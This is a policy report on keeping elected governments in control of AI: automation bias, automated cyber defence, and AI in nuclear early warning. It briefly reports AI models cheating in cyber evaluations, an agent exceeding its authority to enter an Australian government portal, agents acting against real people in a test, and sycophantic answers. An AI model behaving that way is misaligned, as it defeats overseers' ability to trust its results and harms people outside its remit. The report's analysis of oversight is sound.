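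Having the system explain itself may not stop people from deferring to it. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently work better. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

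Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice might also help. Both aircraft experiments did this, but neither included a group that saw the advice first, so they cannot show how much difference it made.

The advice in these experiments amounted to a single label, friend or enemy. A language model can produce a long argument for its answer, which may make a wrong answer more convincing, and the answer may also vary with the person asking. Niu cites research from 2023 in which language models tended to give answers that matched views their users had stated, even when those views were wrong. Models have changed a lot since then, but an official who wants a second opinion from one should still ask without stating their own view, because they may otherwise mistake a repetition of that view for independent confirmation.

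Niu also proposes looking for signs that approval has turned into ratification, such as reviewers seeing fewer options than before, being unable to trace the evidence behind a recommendation, or having no workable way to object. An agency can record these signs, but it cannot easily tell from a signature how much thought the reviewer gave the decision.

### When approval reduces mistakes

A reviewer reduces the number of mistakes only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Let e be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review helps when

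e × c > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose the invented tax authority's system judges 1,000 refund claims and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60 per cent of the errors fixes 30 of them. But if the reviewer also wrongly overturns 5 per cent of the 950 correct judgements, that adds about 48 errors, and the total rises from 50 to 68. If the system got 200 claims wrong instead, the same reviewer would fix 120 errors and add 40, cutting the total to 120.

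A fairly competent reviewer can therefore make a good system worse, which may account for some of the harmful overrides that Green describes. The accuracy case for human approval also weakens as systems improve. This reasoning changes if one kind of mistake is more serious than the other. A reviewer who can only stop actions, such as military strikes, may still be worth having if they wrongly cancel some but prevent a few terrible ones. A government may also want to keep the power to refuse even if using it reduces accuracy somewhat, much as it keeps elected ministers in charge of experts.

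The aircraft experiments give some grounds for optimism about c. In the easier rounds, even the civilians mostly stuck with a correct answer when the algorithm contradicted it. But they could see everything they needed, had just practised the task and had already given their own answer. In the harder rounds, a decisive feature was hidden, so nobody could verify the advice by looking, and participants in the original experiment changed their answers more often. Approval is a real check when the reviewer has independent evidence and the skill to use it. A reviewer who lacks these can still refuse, but has little basis for deciding when to do so.

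Almost none of the people in these studies resembled a minister or a commander in a crisis. Most were members of the public, cadets in their early twenties or doctors doing routine work. The cadets received a tiny amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whatever they answered, and no one's life depended on their answers. A real commander would probably know the task better but face far more pressure. A minister would have advisers but might never have done the task.

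Even careful review may do little to keep the elected government in control, because the person who approves each output is usually an operator several levels below the minister. The operator follows rules about what to approve, how long to take and when to refer a case upwards. If the minister has no say in those rules, the elected government plays no part in the decision, even though a human approves it.

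## Could a government overrule the AI systems that defend its networks?

An intruder can do serious damage inside a computer network before anyone has read the first alert. Public bodies therefore let software take some defensive actions without asking a person each time, and faster attacks give them a reason to let AI systems take more. Elected officials give up little control when a system locks a suspicious account, since an operator can unlock it, but they would give up more if it could attack another country's servers, which is a foreign policy decision.

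### How fast an intrusion moves

Most published timings of attacks come from companies that investigate break-ins and also sell the tools to prevent them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the cases that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. Attackers most often got in through software flaws (32 per cent of cases), followed by deceptive phone calls (11 per cent). On average, they began exploiting a flaw an estimated seven days before its fix came out, so prompt patching would often have been too late. The group that breaks in may then hand its access to another group that deploys ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

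The intruder then moves from the first machine to others. CrowdStrike (2026) found that financially motivated criminals took 29 minutes on average to reach a second machine, and 27 seconds in the fastest case. Many then head for the directory server, which controls accounts and permissions across an organisation, and Sophos puts the time to reach it at 3.4 hours. Theft can start sooner than that, and according to KBI Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier. Sophos also found that attackers launch 88 per cent of ransomware outside business hours.

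At these speeds, an intruder who entered a ministry's network at 2 a.m. on a Saturday would reach a second machine at 2.29 and start copying files at 3.12. Cyprus has one of the stricter reporting rules in Europe, which requires an early warning within six hours and a fuller notification within 72, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus urged to strengthen cyber defences as AI threats accelerate* (2026). Even if the ministry noticed the intruder immediately, its warning would not be due until 8 a.m., almost five hours after the copying began.

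These figures deserve less weight because they come from different sets of clients, and the 72 minutes describes only the fastest quarter of cases. Many intrusions are also slow. Mandiant's median time from entry to discovery was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. A government may have months to respond to spies once it knows about them, so its main problem is detecting them.

The companies also disagree about the role of AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* links the faster thefts to AI and automation. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI. Handovers became faster largely because the first group now installs the second group's preferred tools during the break-in,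 which requires cooperation but not AI. But all these figures predate the much stronger models of 2026.

### What software already does without asking

Defenders can automate four main responses: isolating a machine from the network, revoking an account's access, blocking traffic, and writing and installing patches. Firewalls have blocked traffic automatically for decades. Common security products can also isolate machines and suspend accounts under standing rules, if an organisation turns this on. Phones and web browsers routinely install updates without prompting the user. People have generally kept more control over writing patches, because a software project's maintainers usually review a change before releasing it.

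Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, wants organisations to go further. According to ExecutiveBiz, it argues that waiting for manual approval lets attackers spread, and that systems should automatically isolate machines, block traffic and revoke access within thresholds leaders have approved. This is a clear case of pre-authorisation. The company has services to sell, and there is reason for some caution about its own research. It ranked AI models by how well they attacked a defended network without supporting software, but *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, published by The Next Web, reported that the ranking no longer held once an inexpensive tool was added.

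### Can AI systems repair software?

The best public evidence on automated patching comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43 (68 per cent of those planted). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. Teams submitted patches after 45 minutes on average, at a cost of about 152 dollars per task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a "task" could be any successful submission, such as a demonstration that a flaw existed, so this was not the cost of a patch.

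Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the systems' code and competition records. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, but they found that the winner gained much of its lead because its closest rivals' systems stopped working partway through. About 84 per cent of the winner's patches were correct, compared with 32 per cent for the third-placed team and 23 per cent for the fourth.

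They also tested two simpler AI tools on fixing the same flaws under laboratory conditions. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers rejected 38 per cent from one tool and 46 per cent from the other. Some patches stopped a program from crashing without repairing the cause. One patch made image software produce the wrong colours at the edges. Both tools ran on a model from early 2025, and newer models would probably do better. But an agency that installs every patch that passes its automatic tests will also install the faulty ones that those tests miss.

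Writing a patch is only part of the delay. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* reported that, according to an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that helped run the competition, health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A hospital must check that an update won't disrupt its equipment and find a time to restart the machines. An AI system that writes the patch in 45 minutes hardly shortens that wait unless the hospital also lets it install the patch.

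### Attack has improved faster than anyone can show for defence

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, though The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defences.

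By December AISI had a harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI had disabled the cyber safeguards on the model it tested, and Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which makes individual scores harder to interpret, but the change within eight months was still large.

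There is little comparable evidence for defence. SecurityBrief US reported on a benchmark by Simbian, an AI security company, in which leading models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Simbian has a commercial interest in that result because it sells what the models lack. In a more independent exercise in August 2026, 90 working incident responders ran 1,775 tests on 123 autonomous response systems and tried to defeat their safeguards. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) announced the best entries, but the contest cannot show how often the winning systems would cut off a healthy server in a working ministry.

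The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, but can still do much with it. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. An attacker's AI agent can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, while a single mistake by a defender's agent, such as wrongly shutting down the payroll system, can cause the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent.

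### What governments ordered in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly warned that they expected AI to transform both attack and defence. They wrote in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They urged organisations to patch faster, prepare to contain breaches quickly and use AI to detect flaws and respond to incidents. They addressed business leaders and did not specify which actions an AI system should take without approval.

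Governments have begun to address how they share the work of cyber defence with industry. Baldoni (2026) argues in *Fighting AI with AI* that they need private companies to help contain AI-powered attacks and that the United States is starting to define how. Britain announced a package of protective measures in October (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). But the year's clearest examples of officials taking control involved switching off public services.

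An OpenAI agent on a research task exceeded its authority in June and got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not tell the government until September. The government took the portal offline and moved its data somewhere safer. Officials had plenty of time to act once they knew about the breach, but they learned of it three months after it happened.

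In October, the developers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, released urgent fixes for old flaws that researchers had found with AI. Government agencies across Europe took sites offline as a precaution, according to RNZ and Reuters reports reposted in seemorerocks's *What reports on sites behind sites being taken down worldwide*. Experts feared that attackers would use AI to work out the flaws from the published fixes. Both episodes suggest that officials can still disconnect a website when they want to, but neither tested whether they could overrule an automated defence that had acted against their wishes.

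### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known failure of automated defence came from a faulty update, not an attack. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to watch other programs, so a fault in it can crash the whole computer. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file of new detection rules. One rule tried to read a twenty-first input value when the software supplied only 20, which crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices went down. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments.

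CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did little for those that had, because many crashed again before they could download a correction, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Anyone trying to override the file on a given computer therefore had far less than 78 minutes, and probably only moments after it arrived.

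It was shortly after midnight in Washington, just after five in the morning in London and early afternoon in Sydney. An Australian minister would have been awake and might have saved some machines by ordering departments to disconnect them from the internet. But in the first minutes nobody could have told the minister that a security update was the cause, and the order would have stopped many services. After 05:27 ministers could still decide which hospitals and emergency services should get technicians first, and when to switch to paper.

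A government could have achieved much more beforehand by requiring its suppliers to send each update to a small group of computers first. If this update had gone to only 1 per cent of the affected machines for the first hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The other machines would have waited an hour for new protection. That delay matters when intruders spread within 29 minutes, but only to an organisation facing the technique that the new rules detect. Accepting the delay to limit crashes looks worthwhile for most public bodies.

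Before the outage, however, customers could delay new versions of the Falcon software but not the kind of rules file that caused it. A minister who had ordered departments to hold back updates might have wrongly believed the departments were safe. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive these files. The outage came from a faulty file, not a decision by an AI system, but an AI system that wrote detection rules and sent them out the same way could cause the same damage.

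The lesson is in tension with the warnings of 2026. Haigh advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, and the PHP flaws show why. That leaves time for an hour's trial on a few machines, but not for the months of testing that hospitals usually do.

### Models that a government may not be allowed to use

Defenders and attackers use much the same skill to find flaws in a network, so developers have a reason to restrict their strongest cyber models even though defenders may want them. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework, because it can find previously unknown security flaws when given the right tools and access.

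A supplier's home government may add its own restrictions. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* reported that the Trump administration had taken steps to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable model. An allied government that had planned its defences around Fable could have lost access through a decision its own voters had no part in.

Such restrictions may not matter for long. Willison (2026) pointed out on 30 April that GPT-5.5, which AISI had found comparable to Mythos Preview, was already generally available. AISI estimated that the most capable open-weight model it tested in mid-2026 trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months.

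That delay matters because capabilities are growing so quickly. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* notes that later models beat this trend. At a 4.7-month doubling rate, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about a third to just over half as long as the leading models can. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with access to closed models to prepare. A government without that access gets no head start, because attackers can download the open models on the same day it can.

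Losing access would slow the search for flaws, but firewalls would keep running. The supplier therefore has some bargaining power but little power to block day-to-day defence. A company whose software runs on every government computer is harder to do without, because removing the software leaves the machines exposed until a replacement is in place.

### How much should the system do alone?

The case for wide autonomy is strongest outside working hours, when an intruder can spread before the duty officer has logged in. Large organisations also get more alerts than their staff can read. A poor defence can also be expensive. After ransomware hit Costa Rica in 2022, the response across ten institutions cost about 14 times what they had together spent on cyber security the year before, according to a report summarised by Cyprus Mail. But the causes given in the report were a lack of money, of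 an operational plan and of an enforceable duty to report incidents, none of which more autonomy would have supplied.

A rough calculation helps to separate the actions that suit automation from those that don't. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, H the extra harm an attacker does while the system waits for approval, and D the cost of acting on a false alarm. Acting immediately is better when pH > (1 − p)D, which means when

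p > D / (D + H).

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs 1,000 dollars in lost work, and leaving an intruder on it overnight costs 199,000 dollars. The system should then isolate the laptop if the chance of a real attack is above 0.5 per cent. If wrongly disconnecting a hospital's records would do as much harm as responding late to a real attack, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Being able to reconnect a system quickly reduces the harm of a wrong disconnection, but only if the interruption did no lasting damage. Even if a hospital restores its records within ten minutes, staff may have given a patient the wrong drug while the records were unavailable.

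The calculation treats false alarms as separate events, but in July 2024 they would not have been. One bad rule can trigger the same mistake on every machine at once. An attacker who learns the rules could also set off alerts deliberately and trick the ministry into disconnecting its own machines. Limiting the number of actions guards against both. For example, the system might be allowed to isolate up to 50 machines an hour before it has to call an officer, but fast-moving ransomware could hit a fifty-first before the officer can respond. A minister can set the limit months in advance, weighing the damage from needless disconnections against the damage from attacks that spread while the system waits.

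On present evidence, it looks sensible to give AI systems broad permission to isolate single machines and accounts. There should be tighter limits on what they can do to shared systems, and they should apply patches to a few machines first. The case for letting them act outside the government's own networks is much weaker, especially since AISI has reported that agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

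### Applying the four tests

The table applies the tests of time, judgement, fallback and rules to five decisions. It assumes a government with competent technical staff and ordinary commercial suppliers.

| Decision | In time? | Able to judge? | Possible without AI? | Able to set the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine or account | Often not | Yes, usually afterwards | Yes, but more slowly | Yes, if the agency controls the thresholds |
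| Install an urgent patch | Usually, with less time than before | Only partly, since tests miss errors | Yes, but more slowly | Often only with the supplier's help |
| Disconnect a public service | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose a software flaw | Yes | Yes, while numbers are manageable | Yes | Yes, for flaws the state finds |
| Retaliate | Yes | With difficulty | Yes | Yes, unless a standing permission already applies |

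Isolating a machine is the clearest case of a decision that must be made too quickly for a person to make it, but operators can review the isolation in the morning, release the machine and change the threshold for isolating machines. Disconnecting a service that people rely on is closer to an ordinary policy decision. Officials can weigh the risk of an attack against missed benefit payments, provided that citizens have another way to claim and the system has not already disconnected the service.

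A government that discovers a software flaw can tell the software's maker, so that everyone gets a fix, or keep it secret for its own spying. In the United States, officials from several agencies make this choice under a process that the White House published in 2017, and they usually have days or weeks to decide. But if AI systems find thousands of flaws instead of dozens, the officials will not be able to discuss each one and may let software decide which ones they see.

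Retaliation can usually wait once the defence has blocked an attack, as in Rozenshtein's example. The decision is harder when an attack is still under way and the government could stop it by disabling a server abroad. Attackers often route attacks through hijacked computers, so the server may belong to a hospital or a small business in a friendly country. Permission to disable such servers automatically would turn a defensive measure into foreign policy, and secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to learn about the permission.

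A government is closest to losing control over the security products it installs on nearly every computer. In July 2024 customers could neither delay CrowdStrike's faulty file nor quickly do without its software, so they failed both the rules test and the fallback test. CrowdStrike later gave them back some control over the rules. To be able to refuse an update, a government also needs staff who can judge when to refuse it and a second product they have practised switching to.

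## Would leaders still decide on a nuclear warning or a missile interception?

An American president who receives warning of a nuclear attack may have only minutes to decide how to respond, and nobody else can make that decision. Crews defending against missiles may have only seconds, so armed forces already allow some weapons to fire under rules written beforehand. Several governments have promised to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons in human hands, but they have promised much less about the warning that would lead a president to consider launching them.

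### From the first signal to the order

The United States watches for missiles with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of rocket engines, and with ground radars, which pick up the missiles later in flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that the warning system relies on two independent sources that use different physical principles. Sunlight, for example, can cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it won't produce a false radar echo.

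If the alarm looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they assess the possible attack, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation. The president can choose a prepared war plan and uses personal codes to confirm the order. Advisers may argue, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, estimated that land-based missiles would fire within two minutes and submarines within 15 minutes, and said that nobody could reverse the order.

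A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the US, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Analysts think the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The table shows one schedule that fits these estimates. The flight times come from the Congressional Research Service, but the steps in between are assumptions.

| Event | Missile from Russia | Missile from a nearby submarine |
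|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Duty officers finish a first assessment | Minute 4 | Minute 3 |
| Emergency conference begins | Minute 8 | Minute 4 |
| Radars confirm or contradict the satellites | Minute 13 | Minute 5 |
| President has heard the evidence and options | Minute 16 | Minute 6 |
| Last chance to order a launch before impact | Minute 25 | Minute 10 |
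| Impact | Minute 30 | Minute 15 |

The president has nine minutes to decide in the first case and four in the second. Checking the president's identity, sending the order and firing the land-based missiles take up the last five minutes before impact.

These deadlines apply only if the president wants to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive, and no rule requires that. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out, US forces can withstand an initial attack, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Submarines at sea could retaliate hours later. If the president waits, though, an attack might destroy the land-based missiles and much of the command system.

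Supporters of keeping a prompt-launch option argue that it strengthens deterrence and that a president would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. Critics reply that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Much of the time pressure does come from policy, as the critics say, and a president who is prepared to wait depends far less on a machine's first assessment.

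### How software could settle the matter first

Suppose the president sees a screen that reads "attack, 97 per cent confidence" and lists three possible responses, one marked as recommended. The president still gives the order, but others have already decided which signals count as missiles, how to calculate the confidence level and which response to recommend.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes a machine-learning program that Northrop Grumman was building for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. A good filter could stop a false alarm before it reached the president, but a strict one might also discard the track of a real missile on an unusual path. Whoever sets the threshold, probably an engineer, therefore helps decide what the president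 hears about.

Faster software could also give the president more time. In the submarine case, the president might have six minutes instead of four if software completed the first assessment almost immediately. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI would greatly improve early warning and should be used throughout the nuclear command system, as long as the president still decides whether to use the weapons.

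In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams doubts that this is enough. She argues that the meaning of human control is unclear when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has sped up events so much that leaders need it to keep up. The two extra minutes would help a president only if someone used them to check the assessment.

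AI could also move the decision to before any missile is launched. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* examines "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles before launch through cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes. Rhombus Power, a company in this field, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force. Its software reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate.

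That record doesn't help much in judging a prediction of nuclear attack, because such attacks are so rare. Suppose a system gave warning before 78 per cent of real attacks but also on 22 per cent of ordinary days, and that an attack came on one day in 10,000. Only about one warning in 2,800 would be genuine. Software of this kind can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say theirs identified activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons. A leader considering a strike before the enemy launches would have more time than one with missiles already on the way, but much weaker evidence.

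### What Petrov added

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

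Petrov later said he made his decision because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and the ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He admitted that he had been far from certain. His choice made sense even if a real attack was about as likely as a false alarm, because the Soviet Union could probably still have retaliated after an attack, whereas passing on a false alarm might have started a war.

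Nobody can know whether a nuclear war would have followed if Petrov had reported an attack, though people often credit him with preventing one. He could not launch anything himself. His superiors would have had a few more minutes, and the radars would have continued to show nothing. But Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike at the time, and a confident report from the warning centre could have pushed them towards retaliation.

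An AI system could use some of the same reasoning. Its designers could easily program it to treat a report of only five missiles as suspect. They would have had more trouble anticipating that sunlight on clouds would look like rocket exhaust. Petrov didn't know this either, but he considered the possibility that the satellites were wrong. He also thought that his civilian education had helped, and that colleagues trained purely as soldiers might have passed the alarm on, so a rule requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human will think as he did.

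An American false alarm in November 1979 shows the limits of his reasoning. Data from a training exercise got into the live warning system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. An officer who expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles would have found this one convincing. Staff discovered the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly and finding no missiles.

Separate sensors are valuable only if they don't share the same errors. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the chance of a false satellite alarm is 1 in 1,000, and the sensors never miss a real attack. A satellite alarm is then 100 times as likely to be false as real. If a radar also reports missiles, and its false alarms are just as rare and independent of the satellites', a real attack becomes ten times as likely as a false alarm.

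Now suppose that one AI system interprets both sensors, and that whenever it wrongly detects missiles in the satellite data, it also detects them in the radar data half the time. The second report then only doubles the odds of an attack, and a false alarm is still 50 times as likely as an attack. In either case, the president's screen would show that two sensors had confirmed the attack. Having separate teams and software for each sensor costs more, but without them the second sensor may add little evidence.

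### The Soviet system for retaliating after its leaders were dead

The Soviet Union also prepared for an attack that killed its leaders before they could respond. Its Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. In the usual account, leaders activate it during a crisis. Sensors then monitor for light, radiation and shock waves from nuclear explosions, while the system tests its links to the military command. If the sensors detect explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few officers in a deep bunker. They can fire rockets that fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

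The main dispute is whether Perimeter needs those officers. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, described them as an essential part of the system. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. According to other accounts, Perimeter can launch without anyone's approval. A Russian commander said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but its workings remain secret, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

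Even if Yarynich was right, the officers might not be much of a check. They would receive authority only after losing contact with the command, when they would have little independent evidence to question the sensors. They might also be under orders to fire once the conditions were met.

Perimeter could nevertheless make a mistaken launch less likely. A leader who trusts it to retaliate after an attack has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. This benefit is greater for a country that fears losing its command and most of its weapons in a first strike. ChinaTalk's discussion concludes that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command but the United States does not. A likely reason is that its submarines make the United States more confident that it could retaliate.

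### What the promises of human control cover

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had examined AI and nuclear stability in 2024, told War on the Rocks that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work in the Pentagon's use of AI in 2026. They noted some progress, including the use of AI in cyber security for nuclear command systems.

Other signs suggest this low priority may not last. Agahi reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, has announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data to identify possible threats. Defense Daily's *STRATCOM* reported that the head of Strategic Command, Admiral Richard Correll, included AI in a wider modernisation of the nuclear forces. The United States expects to spend $154 billion on nuclear command and communications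 between 2025 and 2034, so designers have many chances to add AI to systems that may stay in use for decades.

Williams is more worried than Scharre and Depp, partly because she considers more systems, including intelligence, targeting and cyber tools that could influence a nuclear decision without being part of the nuclear command. An intelligence agency might adopt an AI system for ordinary military work, and a president might then rely on it in a nuclear crisis.

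Official commitments mostly protect the launch decision. Their wording differs in ways that matter for early warning.

| Commitment | What must remain human | Warnings | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Covered, if they are critical to the decision | Executive policy, which a later administration can replace |
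| US-China statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not covered | A shared political statement |
| US defence act for 2025, Section 1638 | Positive human action in carrying out the president's decision | Not reserved to humans | Statement of policy, with no penalties |
| US Senate committee draft, June 2026 | The decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Not covered | Would bind the Pentagon if enacted |

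The 2022 review went furthest because it covered "informing" the president's decision as well as executing it. Taken literally, this would require a human to take part in every step of the warning process that was critical to the decision. But the review did not define "critical", and a person who approved an AI assessment without checking it could technically satisfy the requirement.

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they made a narrower commitment, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, told ChinaTalk that he would not call this an agreement, although both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. It was still unusual for China to commit itself on nuclear policy. The statement included no means of verifying compliance and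 no limits on AI in early warning.

Congress turned part of the American position into law a month later. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) described the requirement for positive human action as a policy that Biden and Xi had agreed on, but the two texts differ. The law also requires that AI not compromise how weapons work or how crews check that an order is genuine. In the provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress welcomed the careful use of AI to make early-warning networks more secure. Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft the provision, makes the same point in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* and treats AI in early warning as compatible with human control.

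A Senate committee proposed a stronger rule in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to start a nuclear launch or detonation. The draft left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. An AI system could therefore help draw up the list of targets from which a president chose. Congress had not passed the defence act by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

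The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a fail-safe review that takes AI into account. Such a review independently examines how nuclear weapons and related systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. Congress ordered one in the defence act for 2022. Williams argues that AI undermines some assumptions behind earlier reviews, including that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

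A review could find a shared error that would make two sensors fail together, which would address the main gap in the official promises. But its findings would probably be secret, so most legislators would have to rely on the executive's account.

### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Missile defence crews have worked under pre-authorisation for decades. The Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, can either wait for its crew to approve a target or fire unless someone stops it. The automatic mode is mainly for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for ships, has similar modes. Its crews write rules in advance for the speed, height and direction of targets it may attack. In its most automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets those rules, though a crew member can block the weapons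 with a switch.

Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had misclassified the descending aircraft as a missile designed to attack radars. The inquiry concluded that the computer's criteria, which covered many such missiles from around the world, should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the Patriot crew lacked full communications with other units.

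The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on recognising general threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. According to the inquiry, if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew were in the loop, but they had little evidence against the computer's classification and good reason to fear that waiting would kill them.

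A Patriot shot down the second aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18, on 2 April. According to Scharre's later account, the system had detected a ballistic missile that did not exist, and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The commander did not mean for them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust it. Automatic fire makes sense against a large missile attack, but it was less suited to the war in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions and Patriots faced nine ballistic missiles. The board recommended giving operators more control.

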